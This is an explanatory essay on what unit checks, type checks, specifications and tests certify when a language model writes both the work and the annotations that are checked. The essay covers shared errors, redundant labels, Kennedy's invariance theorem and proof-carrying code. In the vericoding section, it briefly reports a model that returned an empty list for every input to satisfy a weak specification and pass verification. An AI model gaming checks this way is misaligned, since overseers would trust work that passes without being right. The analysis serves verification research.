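# What consistency checks certify when a model also writes the annotations being checked

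## Annotations, consistency checks and who writes them

A consistency check tests whether the labels on a piece of work agree with one another and with the operations in the work. For example, a physicist compares the units on the two sides of an equation, and a compiler often checks the types of the values in code. Language models now write many of these labels along with the work itself. When the labels and the work agree, the work may be right, or the model may have made the same mistake in both.

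Take a car that travels at 20 metres per second for 30 seconds. Distance is speed times time, and the units multiply along with the numbers:

$$20\ \mathrm{m/s} \times 30\ \mathrm{s} = 600\ \mathrm{m}$$

The seconds cancel and leave metres, the right unit for a distance, so the check passes. If the next line adds the distance to the time, 600 m + 30 s, no unit fits the sum and the check fails. Trail of Bits' *Spotting issues in DeFi with dimensional analysis* uses the formula "speed = distance + time" in the same way: a reader can reject it from its units alone, without remembering the correct formula. But if someone misread the speedometer and the car was really travelling at 25 metres per second, the calculation still gives 600 metres when the true distance is 750, and every unit still matches. A stray factor of one half in the formula would also pass the check.

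### The terms

A *dimension* is a kind of quantity, such as length or time. A *unit* is an agreed amount of it, such as the metre or the second. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines a quantity's dimension as a product of powers of base quantities, "omitting any numerical factor". Speed has the dimension length divided by time, whether it is measured in metres per second or miles per hour. Halving a speed doesn't change its dimension, which is why the stray one half went unnoticed. Different kinds of quantity can also share a unit. One per second is the unit of both frequency and radioactive decay, as JCGM points out in its entry on *measurement unit*, and only the special names hertz and becquerel distinguish the two.

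Programmers use a broader label, the *type*. OpenDSA's textbook chapter *Types in Programming Languages* defines a type as a category for an expression, based on the kind of value it stands for, such as a whole number or a piece of text. A type system is the set of rules for combining these categories, and it prevents only some errors. For example, an ordinary type checker can confirm before a program runs that both numbers in a division are whole numbers, but it generally cannot confirm that the second one isn't zero.

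Some programming languages include units of measure in their types. Microsoft's *Units of Measure in F#* (2008), which opens with NASA's loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter to a confusion of metric and English units, shows the F# compiler rejecting an attempt to add a height to an acceleration. According to the *Units of Measure* chapter of the F# specification, the compiler then erases the units, so they play no part when the program runs. A unit label, right or wrong, can therefore trigger an error at compile time but can't change the program's answer.

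Here, an *annotation* is any type, unit, label or specification that someone attaches to a value, a program or a step of reasoning to state what it should be. *Assessing the Type Annotation Burden* (Ore, Elbaum and colleagues, 2018) divides type checking into a system of rules, a mechanism that enforces them, and an association that links each variable (a named value in a program) to its type. The rules and the mechanism are the same for every user of the tool, but the association is a judgement. In one of the paper's examples, `dist_meters = r * time_seconds`, the name `r` doesn't indicate a unit, but a competent reader can work out from the rest of the line that it must be in metres per second. This is a sensible way to fill in a missing label, but a label inferred this way can't then contradict the line it came from.

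A *specification* states what a program or an argument should achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* sets out the philosopher Turner's view that a text is a specification when it has "correctness jurisdiction" over the thing built. If the product doesn't match its specification, the builder changes the product, whereas if it doesn't match a description, the writer corrects the description. The same sentence can be either. A model that looks over its finished code and writes down what the code does has produced a description, even if it labels the text a specification.

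A specification can also fail to capture what its writer intended. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) collects tasks in which a model must write a program and prove that it meets a given specification. One task was to sort a list of numbers and remove duplicates. Its specification required the result to be sorted, and required a number to be in the result exactly when it was in the original list and occurred once in the result. An empty list meets the second condition because no number is in it, and so none occurs in it once. The model wrote a program that returned an empty list for every input, and the proof checker accepted it.

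Finally, an *anchor* is an annotation fixed by something other than the work's author, such as a library's documentation, an interface standard or a measurement. Trail of Bits found one while auditing CAP Labs, a project in decentralised finance (financial services that run as programs on a blockchain). The code passed a number of decimal places to a function whose input is defined as an amount of tokens by a public standard, ERC-4626. One of the two conflicting labels therefore came from the standard, not from CAP Labs. Trail of Bits note that an analyst can catch this error without knowing what the rest of the code is for.

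### Three jobs

The three jobs are producing the work, annotating it and checking the annotations. In the CAP Labs case, a different party did each one: the project wrote the code, the standard's writers fixed the label, and the auditors compared the two. A programmer working in F# writes both the formula and the units, and leaves the checking to the compiler. An auditor who labels somebody else's undocumented program and then looks for mismatches does both the annotating and the checking. A programmer who checks their own code against a published standard does the producing and the checking, while the standard supplies the annotations. A model that solves a problem, labels each step and then reports whether the labels agree does all three jobs.

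Some of these combinations are more worrying than others. If the party that checks is careless or biased, an independent program can do the checking instead, and such programs exist for units and types. But if the same party produces the work and annotates it, no checker can fix that, because every checker takes the annotations as given. *Self-annotation* means that a model wrote the annotations on work it produced.

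Models now write several kinds of annotations. They write units into code comments, for instance through the plugin described in Trail of Bits' *Try our new dimensional analysis Claude plugin* (2026), which calls the model's first labels "anchors". A developer can run the plugin on code that the model itself wrote. Models also write types when they program in languages that require or allow them, and they label steps of reasoning, as GPT-5 did with its own arithmetic in Perrier's *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (2025). They also write specifications and tests for their own programs. A test is a small specification that gives the expected output for a particular input. If the model also supplied the expected output, running the test compares the model's code with the model's opinion of what the code should produce, without checking either against an outside source.

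### Four outcomes

In the car example, the dial shows 72 kilometres per hour, or 20 metres per second. The formula should give an answer in metres. The author must put a number into the formula and label that number with a unit, and can get either wrong.

| Work | Annotation | Number and label | Answer | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 20, "m/s" | 600 m | passes |
| right | wrong | 20, "km/h" | 600 m | fails (false alarm) |
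| wrong | right | 72, "km/h" | 2,160 m | fails (error caught) |
| wrong | wrong in the same way | 72, "m/s" | 2,160 m | passes |

The results in the table depend on the checker comparing units. A checker that compared only dimensions would pass all four rows, because kilometres per hour times seconds also gives a length. They also depend on the error being visible in a label. The misread dial in the first example would pass the check with a correct label.

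Both failures in the table prompt somebody to investigate, though not necessarily in the right place. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) observes that when one pipeline generates the specification, the program and the proof together, it is often unclear which of them caused a failure. The bottom row is a *shared error*, a mistake that appears in both the work and its annotation, so that the two agree. It produces a *false acceptance*, a wrong piece of work that passes the check, and nobody is prompted to investigate. This is arguably worse than having no annotation, because the next reader sees 2,160 metres with units on every term and a passed check.

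A wrong entry and a wrong annotation pass the check only if the two mistakes match. If the author had labelled the 72 "feet per second", the check would have failed. When two people work separately, their mistakes match only by coincidence or because the same thing confused them both. A single author can make both mistakes because of one false belief, since someone who thinks the dial reads in metres per second will enter 72 and write "m/s" next to it.

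Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) give a real example of the matching in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*. A widely used Java library has a function that should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. An old version wrongly reported "abc" and "abc" as different when the program stored them in two different formats. A model shown that version wrote a test asserting that the two are different. The faulty code passes the test and the repaired code fails it, which is how Zhao and colleagues define a "misguided" test. They object to an earlier measure that counted every test passed by faulty code as misguided, because most such tests don't use the input that triggers the bug, so the repaired code passes them too. Wrong work can therefore pass a test either because the test contains the same error or because it doesn't check for that error, and we can't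 tell which from the pass alone.

People had written that Java function. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied models that write both the code and the tests. They had five models write ten solutions to each of a large set of programming tasks, kept solutions that were wrong but failed no more than half of the reference tests, and chose the hardest to detect for each task. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code exposed about 14% of the faults, while tests written before any code exposed 25%. Selecting hard faults lowers both figures, so neither is a general detection rate, but the gap between them is evidence that models carry mistakes from the code into the tests. Even the tests written before any code missed three quarters of these faults, perhaps because they didn't cover the relevant inputs, or perhaps because the model misread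 the task both when writing the code and when writing the tests.

### How much a pass is worth

The question can now take an exact form. Before the check there is some chance that the work is wrong. After a pass, that chance changes according to Bayes' rule, here in terms of odds (the chance of wrong divided by the chance of right):

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{right})}$$

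The check contributes only the last fraction. If wrong work passes as often as right work, that fraction is 1, and a pass gives no information about whether the work is right, however rigorous the checker is.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed three models a task description and a program, without revealing whether the program was right, and asked for a formal specification. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification. On 500 right programs, 277 of 1,500 attempts passed (18.5%). On 903 wrong programs, 185 of 2,709 passed (6.8%). In this setting, the pass rate for wrong programs was therefore about 0.37 times the rate for right ones. If half of all programs were wrong, a pass would lower the chance that a program was wrong from 50% to roughly 27%, which is useful evidence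 but far from proof of correctness. Wang and colleagues conclude that "verification pass is not always a success signal".

They also sorted the 185 false acceptances, using an automatic procedure that agreed only moderately with human judges. In 111 cases the specification repeated the program's mistake, and in 74 it was too weak to expose it. Human contestants wrote the programs, so the mistakes were not the models' own. A model annotating its own program could well do worse, since it has already made the mistake once.

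Wrong work gets past a sound checker by two routes. Let *f* be the share of wrong work whose error no label of the relevant sort could show, like the misread dial. For the rest, let *s* be the chance that the annotation fails to show the error, whether because it repeats the mistake or because it is too loose. Then

$$P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong}) = f + (1-f)\,s$$

Suppose, for illustration, that right work always passes, half of all work is wrong, and *f* is 0.3. With a careful outside annotator and *s* at 0.05, a pass lowers the chance of error from 50% to 25%. With the same checker but an author who usually repeats the mistake, and *s* at 0.8, a pass lowers it only to 46%. *f* depends on what the kind of check can detect even with perfect labels, which for units follows from algebra. *s* depends on who wrote the annotations, what they had in front of them, and how many of the labels are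 anchors.

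## What a unit check proves mathematically

A unit checker uses only how a program adds, multiplies, compares and assigns quantities, and ignores most of the numbers. Each of these operations gives an equation between units, and the checker reports an error when no choice of units satisfies all the equations. Since the equations are linear, we can work out exactly which mistakes the checker can report, and how many labels a program needs before any two of them can conflict.

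### Turning a program into equations

Checkers store a unit as a list of exponents. With the metre and the second as base units, metres per second is (1, −1) and metres per second squared is (1, −2). A *dimensionless* quantity, a pure number such as a ratio, is (0, 0). Multiplying two quantities adds their lists, and dividing them subtracts one list from the other. As Allen (2026) points out in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*, the order in which a unit is written then doesn't matter, so kg·m/s² and m·kg/s² are the same list.

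Write [x] for the list of exponents that belongs to a variable x. The rules are:

| In the program | Equation |
|---|---|
| `a + b`, `a - b` or `a < b` | [a] = [b] |
| `x = e` | [x] = [e] |
| `a * b` | the product has [a] + [b] |
| `a / b` | the quotient has [a] − [b] |
| `a**3` | the cube has 3[a] |
| the label "metre" on x | [x] = (1, 0) |

Addition and subtraction give the same equation, so swapping a plus sign for a minus sign never changes the outcome of the check.

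Numbers that a programmer types directly into the code, called *literals*, need their own rule. *Programming languages and dimensions* (Kennedy, 1996), the thesis behind the F# system, makes every literal except zero dimensionless. If the number 1 could have any unit, a programmer could turn seconds into metres by multiplying by 1. Zero can have any unit, because otherwise a program couldn't test whether a length was negative. A checker also can't infer a literal's unit from its size, so it can't recognise 9.8 as a metric value.

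### Solving the equations

Kennedy's method works through the program one expression at a time. It gives each unknown unit a fresh variable, and when two units must agree, it looks for a substitution that makes them equal, a step called *unification*. Units form an abelian group, meaning that they multiply in any order, each has an inverse, and multiplying by the dimensionless unit changes nothing. Two units are therefore equal when their ratio is dimensionless, so unifying them requires solving an equation in whole numbers.

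Suppose a program adds `x*x` to `y*y*y`. The square of x's unit must equal the cube of y's. If we write x's unit as w times y's unit, the equation becomes w²y² = y³, so y has the unit w² and x has the unit w³. If w is the metre, x is a volume and y is an area. Kennedy's thesis uses a version of Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors to shrink the exponents step by step in this way. Kennedy proved that the method always finds the most general solution if there is one, and otherwise reports failure. So if a program passes, even a wrong one, some assignment of units satisfies every equation.

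CamFort, a checker for the scientific programming language Fortran, solves all the equations together. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (Danish, Orchard and Rice, 2024) puts them into a matrix with one row for each equation and one column for each unknown unit, and puts the known units on the right-hand side. The *rank* of a matrix is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, the equations conflict exactly when adding the right-hand side to the matrix as an extra column raises its rank.

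Either method can yield a single solution, a family of solutions, or none, as Haynes (2026) explains in *Dimensional Type Systems and Deterministic Memory Management*. Only the last is an error. Haynes, who is designing a programming language with units, adds that the compiler checks generated code by the same rules as any other code, and that the source of the annotations makes no difference once the compiler has established that two dimensions are equal. That is a sensible design for a checker, but it means that an anchor and a model's guess enter the matrix as identical rows.

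### How many labels can conflict

A unit check can find a contradiction only if at least one label names an actual unit. In a program with no labels, every equation relates sums of exponent lists to one another, with no nonzero constants, so setting every list to zero satisfies them all. This solution makes every quantity dimensionless, and the program passes whatever it computes. Functions such as sine and the exponential, which accept only dimensionless arguments, don't change this, because the solution already meets that requirement.

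Without labels, the expression `sqrt(x) + x` passes the check even if x was meant to be a length, which would make the expression nonsense. The square root halves the exponents, so the addition requires half of [x] to equal [x], which is possible only if x is dimensionless. Danish and colleagues use this example to argue that inference is useful even without labels, since a programmer who looks over the inferred units would notice that x has none. A careful programmer may well notice this, but the checker itself will report an error only if somebody labels x with a unit such as metres.

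A small example in Orchard, Rice and Oshmyan's *Evolving Fortran types with inferred units-of-measure* computes a velocity `v = x / t` and a speed `s = abs(v)`. This gives two equations in four unknown units, and CamFort reports that only `x` and `t` need labels, because the other two units follow from theirs. `x` and `t` are the *critical variables*, which *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification* (Orchard, Contrastin and colleagues, 2020) defines as a minimal set of variables whose units determine all the rest. A program may have more than one such set, and CamFort reads one off the matrix after simplifying it.

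The number of labels that can conflict follows from a count of rows. Let a program have *n* unknown units and *r* independent equations, and let an author add *k* labels that between them determine every unit. The combined system has *r* + *k* rows, but its rank can't exceed the number of unknowns, and since the labels determine everything, it is exactly *n*. The remaining rows follow from the others, and each of them gives a condition that the labels may or may not meet:

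$$\text{redundant labels} = k + r - n$$

With x and t labelled in the velocity program, this comes to 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. Suppose the programmer had written `v = t / x` by mistake. The checker would infer that v is in seconds per metre and pass the program. If the programmer had also labelled v in metres per second, the count would be 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the check would fail. (When the labels leave some units undetermined, the rank of the combined system takes the place of *n*, so one part of a program can have redundant labels while another part has none.)

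If an author labels exactly the critical variables, none of the labels is redundant, so the equations have a solution whatever units the author writes down. Every program then passes, whether or not it is correct, so a pass is no evidence that the program is correct.

Labelling only the critical variables takes the least work, but it leaves out exactly the labels that could have exposed a mistake. Orchard and colleagues report that inference reduced the number of labels needed by about 80% in a collection of small Fortran programs. They present this reduction as a way to get scientists to use unit checking at all, and they are probably right that few people would label every variable in a climate model.

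Redundancy is also not enough by itself. CamFort can write the units it infers back into the source code as comments. Every variable then has a label, so *k* equals *n* and the formula gives *r* redundant labels. Because these labels were inferred from the code, they can't conflict with it as it stands. They can conflict with a later edit, which is why Danish and colleagues recommend them for maintenance. The same is true of labels from a model that gives a variable whatever unit makes the line balance. The formula counts opportunities for a conflict, but a label can conflict with the current code only if its author had some reason for it other than that code.

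The rule that labels on critical variables can't cause a contradiction has one exception. The count depends on allowing fractional exponents, but Kennedy allows only whole numbers, arguing that a unit such as the square root of a kilogram makes no physical sense. A label can then fail on its own. If a program contains `y = x*x` and the author labels y in metres, x would need the exponent one half, so Kennedy's algorithm reports failure. Another example in the thesis adds x², y⁵ and z⁶, which requires the exponents in x's unit to be multiples of 15, so labelling x in metres fails too. Allen permits fractional exponents because some quantities in quantum mechanics have them, and both labels pass under that rule.

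### A ballistics program

The running example in Danish and colleagues' paper computes the height of an object thrown into the air:

`x = 0.5*a*t*t + v0*t + x0`

Here `a` is the acceleration due to gravity, which the program sets to −9.8. The starting speed `v0` is 20, the starting height `x0` is 0, and `t` is the time. The terms that the program adds must all have the same unit as x, which gives three equations:

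$$[x] = [x_0], \qquad [v_0] + [t] = [x_0], \qquad [0.5] + [a] + 2[t] = [x_0]$$

If the unit of the literal 0.5 counts as an unknown, there are six unknowns and three equations, so three labels suffice. CamFort suggests a, v0 and x. From these the equations give the units of x0 and t, and also the unit of 0.5:

$$[0.5] = 2[v_0] - [x] - [a]$$

With the correct labels (metres per second squared, metres per second, and metres), the formula gives 2(1, −1) − (1, 0) − (1, −2) = (0, 0), so 0.5 is a pure number, as it should be. If the author mislabels a as metres per second, the formula gives (0, −1), and the equations hold only if 0.5 means "0.5 per second".

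Whether the checker reports this depends on its rule for literals. If 0.5 has to be dimensionless, there are only five unknowns, so one of the three labels is redundant (3 + 3 − 5 = 1), and the check fails. If 0.5 can have any unit, the checker assigns it "per second" and the check passes.

| Labels and code | Unit that the equations give 0.5 | If 0.5 must be dimensionless | If 0.5 can have any unit |
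|---|---|---|---|
| all labels correct | none | passes | passes |
| a mislabelled as m/s | per second | fails | passes |
| labels correct, but one factor of t missing after a | second | fails | passes |
| feet in place of metres in every label | none | passes | passes |
| a, v0 and x all labelled dimensionless | none | passes | passes |

F# follows Kennedy and treats 0.5 as dimensionless. CamFort's rules differ between parts of a program. Inside a function or subroutine, a nonzero literal is dimensionless unless the program assigns it directly to a labelled variable. In the main body of a program, each literal gets a fresh unknown unit. The ballistics line is in the main body, which is consistent with the tool's request for three labels, since two would have been enough if 0.5 were dimensionless. Danish and colleagues warn that if literals could have any unit, somebody could drop a factor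 of t from this line and the checker would infer that 0.5 was in seconds. They give this as the reason for the stricter rule inside functions, but under their own formal rules the example program gets the looser one. The looser rule is meant to let a programmer label one variable and have its unit spread through the code without labelling every number.

Extra labels on the variables would not solve this. If the author also labels t in seconds, there is one redundant label, but the condition it creates is [x] = [v0] + [t], which doesn't involve a. The unit of 0.5 appears only in the equation that contains a, so some unit for 0.5 will satisfy that equation even if a's label is wrong, whatever labels the author gives x, x0, v0 and t. To expose the mistake, somebody has to fix the unit of 0.5, for instance by moving the line into a function.

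The row with feet is a different kind of failure, and no rule about literals prevents it. If a set of labels satisfies the equations, it still satisfies them after "metre" is replaced with "foot" throughout. The all-dimensionless solution is the extreme case, where every base unit is replaced with "none". The feet labels are still wrong, because −9.8 is the acceleration in metres per second squared, and in feet per second squared it would be about −32.2. CamFort can't detect this error because it gives a bare number the unit of the labelled variable it is assigned to.

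If an object actually starts at 20 feet per second, the program gives its height after one second as 15.1 feet, when the true height is about 3.9 feet. An anchor would expose the mistake. For example, if the program passed the height to a library function whose documentation required metres, that requirement would conflict with the height's label of feet.

### Kennedy's invariance theorem

If the labels are right, a unit check that passes proves something about what the program computes.

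In *Formalizing an Extensional Semantics for Units-of-Measure*, a set of slides from 2008, Kennedy says that nothing goes wrong when a program with a unit error runs, because the running program has only numbers and no units. The error shows up when somebody changes units. In one example, a program compares a mass with a time and prints a character if the mass is smaller. Given 1 kilogram and 2 seconds, it prints the character, since 1 is less than 2. Given the same mass as 2.2 pounds, it doesn't. A program that compares two masses gives the same result whether both are in kilograms or both are in pounds. Kennedy claims that being correct about units means that changing the units of the inputs changes only the units of the output.

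Danish and colleagues give an example of a function whose result depends on the unit of its input, `f(x) = x + 2`, where the 2 takes whatever unit x has. An input of 1 inch gives 3 inches, or 7.62 centimetres, but the same length entered as 2.54 centimetres gives 4.54 centimetres. This is another reason not to let literals take arbitrary units.

Kennedy (1997), in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure*, proved that every program that passes the check has the property. Take a function that accepts a number in any unit u and returns a number in u², and suppose that it always finishes. If somebody multiplies the input by a positive factor k, as when converting feet to inches, the output has to change by k²:

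$$f(kx) = k^2 f(x)$$

Now set x to 1. Then f(k) = k²·f(1) for every positive k. If we call the constant f(1) by the name c, the function is

$$f(x) = c\,x^2 \qquad \text{for } x > 0$$

The type leaves only the number c undetermined, with one exception. Negative inputs can have a separate constant, because the program can test the sign of x.

The unit label alone rules out every function that isn't a constant multiple of x², such as x³, x² + x and x² + 1. But the check doesn't constrain c. A function for the area of a circle passes if it uses 3.41 in place of 3.14, or if its author mistook the diameter for the radius and got four times the area. It also passes if c is zero or negative. For positive inputs, c is the only unknown, so a single trusted value settles it. Someone who knows the area of one circle independently of the program can compare it with the program's answer. Together with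 the unit check, a match confirms the function for circles of every size.

This form of the theorem applies to functions that accept any unit. A function that accepts only metres may contain constants in metres. It could, for example, add 3 metres to its input before squaring it, so passing a unit check constrains its form less.

For some types, no useful function exists. Kennedy shows that nobody can write a square root function that works for every unit with only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and comparison. Methods for finding roots begin with a guess. For the side of a square, the guess has to be a length, but the input supplies only an area. If the program makes up a length, as Allen shows, its choice of unit changes the calculation. For a square of 4 square metres, one step of Newton's method gives 2.5 metres from a guess of 1 metre, but 200.005 metres from a guess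 of 1 centimetre.

With several inputs, the check leaves open a function where there was a constant before. The classic example is the time a pendulum takes to swing, which might depend on its mass m, its length l, the acceleration due to gravity g and the angle θ of the swing. The units force the answer into the form

$$T = \sqrt{l/g}\;\varphi(\theta)$$

The time cannot depend on the mass, because no other input has a unit of mass that could cancel it. A program that made the time proportional to the mass would fail the check, provided that its labels were right. But the check allows φ to be any function of the angle. The correct value is close to 2π for small swings, but the check would also accept 2, θ², or a table of random numbers.

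The Pi theorem gives the general rule for how much a unit check leaves open. The exponents of each input's units form a column of a matrix. If there are *N* inputs and the matrix has rank *R*, the units leave open a function of *N* − *R* dimensionless combinations of the inputs. The pendulum has four inputs and rank 3, so one combination, the angle, remains. If the program also used the radius of the weight at the end of the pendulum, the ratio of the radius to the length would be dimensionless too, and the program could depend on it in any way. A unit check therefore tends to constrain programs least when they have many inputs of the same kind.

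### Mistakes that correct labels can't expose

In the previous section's formula, *f* was the share of wrong work whose error no label could show. For unit checks, we can use algebra to determine which wrong work belongs in that share.

A unit check doesn't catch wrong constants, as the circle shows, or wrong signs. The ballistics line passes if it subtracts `v0*t`, and it passes without that term because the remaining terms still have matching units. It also passes if somebody types 98 for the acceleration. Haynes notes more generally that a value in metres may be on the scale of nanometres or of astronomy.

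A unit check also misses mix-ups between different quantities with the same dimension. Kennedy gives the example of torque and energy. Torque measures how hard a force turns something, and a force supplies energy when it pushes something along. Both have the dimension of force times distance, so a program that adds them passes the check, although the sum is meaningless. The check also misses mix-ups between two dimensionless quantities, such as an angle and a probability, and between two variables of the same kind, such as the starting height and the current height.

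What a unit check catches depends partly on the author's choice of base units. Adding more base units catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. The thesis mentions that lengths along three axes could be treated as three separate dimensions. Torque would then involve the product of two different lengths and energy the square of one, so the checker would distinguish them. But the energy a force supplies along one axis would also have a different unit from the energy it supplies along another, so the checker would reject a program that correctly added them.

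Even the ordinary rules produce some false alarms. The equation (v − v)(v + t) = 0, with v a velocity and t a time, is true in every system of units because the first bracket is always zero. A checker still rejects it for adding a velocity to a time. Kennedy considers such an equation clearly wrong dimensionally and only trivially true. Passing therefore guarantees that a program behaves properly when the units change, but a program can fail just because the checker couldn't establish this.

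### Declared conversion factors

The theorem is limited in practice because Kennedy's language can't convert between units. Converting metres to feet means multiplying by a number that depends on the size of the foot, so the conversion lacks the invariance property the theorem describes. F# leaves the programmer to write the conversion factor. As Allen points out, F# checks the factor's unit, but nothing connects the number 3.28084 to feet and metres. If a programmer typed 3.82084 with the label "feet per metre", the program would pass.

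Allen's calculus, a small formal programming language, takes its factors from declarations. Consider three of them:

- yard = 3 foot
- foot = 0.3048 metre
- yard = 0.9 metre

The last contains a typing error, since a yard is 0.9144 metres. A program could convert yards to metres directly, or through feet, and get different answers. To detect this, go round the loop from yard to foot to metre and back to yard. The units cancel, so the factors ought to multiply to 1. They give

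$$\frac{3 \times 0.3048}{0.9} = 1.016$$

and the checker rejects the declarations. Allen's theorem says that a set of declarations is consistent if and only if every such dependency, meaning every combination of the declared ratios in which the units cancel, multiplies to exactly 1. The test uses exact fractions, so rounding can't hide a conflict.

Taking logarithms turns each declaration into a linear equation between the sizes of two units, so the earlier way of counting applies again. The three declarations have rank 2, so one is redundant. If "yard = 3 foot" is deleted, the checker accepts the other two, but a yard is then 0.9 metres, and a hundred yards convert to 90 metres instead of 91.44. If "foot = 0.3048 metre" is deleted instead, the checker also accepts what remains, but the foot is now wrong too, at 0.3 metres. Only deleting the mistyped declaration gives the right answer, and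 the figure 1.016 doesn't indicate which of the three that is. A programmer who removed one declaration as a duplicate could easily hide the error that the checker had reported.

Here, too, redundancy fails to catch an error that the declarations share. Someone who thinks a foot is 0.3 metres might write "foot = 0.3 metre", "yard = 3 foot" and "yard = 0.9 metre". The product is exactly 1, so the set passes. Allen calls the sizes that satisfy the declarations "an exchange-rate table, not a measurement".

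A consistent set of declarations may still be incomplete. If an author declares the metre and the foot as units of length without giving a factor between them, the declarations don't contradict each other, but a program can't convert one unit to the other. Allen's checker also rejects such a set. When it accepts a set, every conversion has exactly one factor, but whether that factor is correct depends on who wrote the declarations.

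Allen gives a procedure for determining whether an error in the conversion factors can affect a program's answer. It covers programs that take and return numbers, vectors or matrices, and it has three possible verdicts. Suppose the declared foot is 0.3 metres instead of 0.3048, and x is a length in metres.

The procedure may certify that no error in the declared factors can change the answer. This happens if the program converts x to feet and then back to metres, because the second step undoes whatever factor the first step uses.

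Or it may *give a ratio* through which an error would scale the answer. If the program converts x to feet and stops there, the ratio is metre to foot, and every answer comes out 1.6% too high. The ratio can also have exponents. One of Allen's examples computes the square of a velocity from a distance in feet and reports it in metric units, so its ratio is the square of foot to metre, and the same mistake makes that answer about 3.1% too low.

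The procedure may instead *decline* to give a verdict. Suppose the program converts x to feet and adds a length y that was already in feet. A mistake in the declared factor affects x but not y, so the error in the sum depends on the sizes of both, and no single ratio describes it. The procedure errs on the side of declining. It declines even if the program multiplies the converted length by zero before adding y, although the declared factor then has no effect. It also declines whenever a program mentions a unit as a constant, which a programmer would have to do to write a conversion by hand.

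A certificate covers only the declared factors, so a program with a wrong formula can still be certified. A certified program gives the same answer whatever values the table contains, so running it can't reveal a mistake in the table. For example, a test that converts a length to feet and back would pass even if the conversion library had the wrong value for the foot.

Allen ran into an error of this kind while proving the theorems in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The language model Claude Fable 5 did much of the Lean work. The code had a bug in how it substituted one expression for another inside a formula. Every test passed because the tests applied two operations in a row, which cancelled out the bug's effect. The bug was discovered only during the proof of a general law about how substitutions combine.

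## When an untrusted author of annotations does no harm, and when it does

Some checkers accept annotations from untrusted authors. The Java virtual machine, for example, runs code from strangers and checks it using type labels that came with the code. There are proofs that this kind of self-annotation is safe even if the author is trying to cheat, because the receiver of the code decides what the check has to establish.

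### Proof-carrying code

Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) begins with a practical problem. Programs can run faster inside an operating system's kernel, but a single bad memory access there can do serious damage, and checking every access while the program runs is slow. Necula's solution is to make the program's author prove in advance that every access is safe. It works in five steps:

1. The receiver publishes a *safety policy*. The policy gives a condition that must hold before each dangerous instruction, along with what the program may assume when it starts and must guarantee when it finishes.
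2. The producer writes the program and attaches an *invariant* to each loop. This is a statement that should be true whenever execution reaches that point.
3. From the program, the invariants and the policy, the producer computes a logical formula called the *verification condition*, proves it, and sends everything to the receiver.
4. The receiver computes the verification condition again from the program that arrived, and checks that the proof is a proof of that formula.
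5. If it is, the receiver runs the program with no further checks.

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) tried this on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. The receiver had to check each proof only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in the interpreted language that kernels commonly used for filtering.

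The program's author writes the invariants as annotations. In a later textbook chapter with the same title, Necula says that they are "required but cannot be trusted to be correct". The receiver can still use them because, as in a proof by induction, it assumes each invariant at the start of a stretch of code and requires a proof of the next one at the end.

Suppose a program adds up an array of 10 numbers in positions 0 to 9, and the policy forbids reading any other position. The program sets `i` to 0 and then repeats this loop:

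`if i = 10, stop; total = total + array[i]; i = i + 1`

The invariant has to pass three tests:

| Invariant | True at the start? | Makes every read safe? | Still true after one round? |
|---|---|---|---|
| i is between 0 and 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| i is between 1 and 10 | no | yes | yes |
| i is 0 | yes | yes | no |
| i is any whole number | yes | no | yes |

The receiver accepts the program only with the first invariant. With any of the others, it rejects a safe program, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

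Suppose the producer wrongly thinks the array has 11 numbers. The loop stops at 11, and the invariant states that i is between 0 and 11, so the program and its annotation share an error. The check still fails, because the invariant allows i to be 10 and the policy forbids reading position 10. No other invariant would help. Any invariant that is true at the start and preserved by every round must allow i to be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, where the read breaks the policy. The array's length is an anchor here because the receiver did not take it from the producer. If the receiver had, the faulty program would have passed.

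Necula proves the general result for any program and any set of invariants. If the verification condition has a proof and the program starts in a state the policy allows, the program reads only valid memory, and if it finishes, it meets the policy's final condition. Tampering with the program or the proof therefore either causes a rejection or produces another safe program.

A receiver could lose this protection by believing a single annotation. In his textbook chapter, Necula considers a label that marks a point in the program as unreachable, which lets the receiver skip the code after it. A dishonest producer could put the label just before a forbidden read. As an exercise, Necula asks readers to support the label without letting the producer "lie". One solution is to demand a proof that the assumptions at that point contradict one another, which can happen only if execution never gets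 there.

The guarantee also covers only what the policy specifies. Necula's main example in 1997 is a function that adds up the integers in a list, and the policy requires only that it read memory safely and return an integer. A function that returned 7 for every list would pass. The method could establish that the sum is correct if the receiver first wrote a policy that defines the correct sum.

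### Stack maps in Java

Java applies the same idea on a large scale. A Java compiler turns a program into bytecode, the instructions for the Java virtual machine. Before running the bytecode, the machine checks that each instruction will receive values of the right type, so that a program can't, for example, treat a number as a reference to an object. This is hardest where execution can reach an instruction by two routes, because the values may have different types depending on the route.

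Before Java 6, the Java virtual machine worked out the type of each local variable and temporary value itself, which was slow, as *Understanding The StackMapTable Method Attribute* (2025) explains. Compilers now supply a *stack map*, which gives these types at the start of every block of instructions. According to the virtual machine's specification (OpenJDK, 2019), the type checker uses these maps "to generate a proof of the type safety". Stack maps are still in use, and OpenJDK (2026) revised the rules for them in a draft that July.

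*Verified lightweight bytecode verification* (Klein and Nipkow, 2001) gives an example of a loop that execution enters with an object of class B and re-enters with an object of class A. B is a subclass of A, so the correct label for the start of the loop is A, which covers both. If the compiler wrote B, the verifier would reject the program because an A arrives from the end of the loop. If the compiler wrote a more general type than A, the start of the loop would pass, but any later instruction that needed an A would fail.

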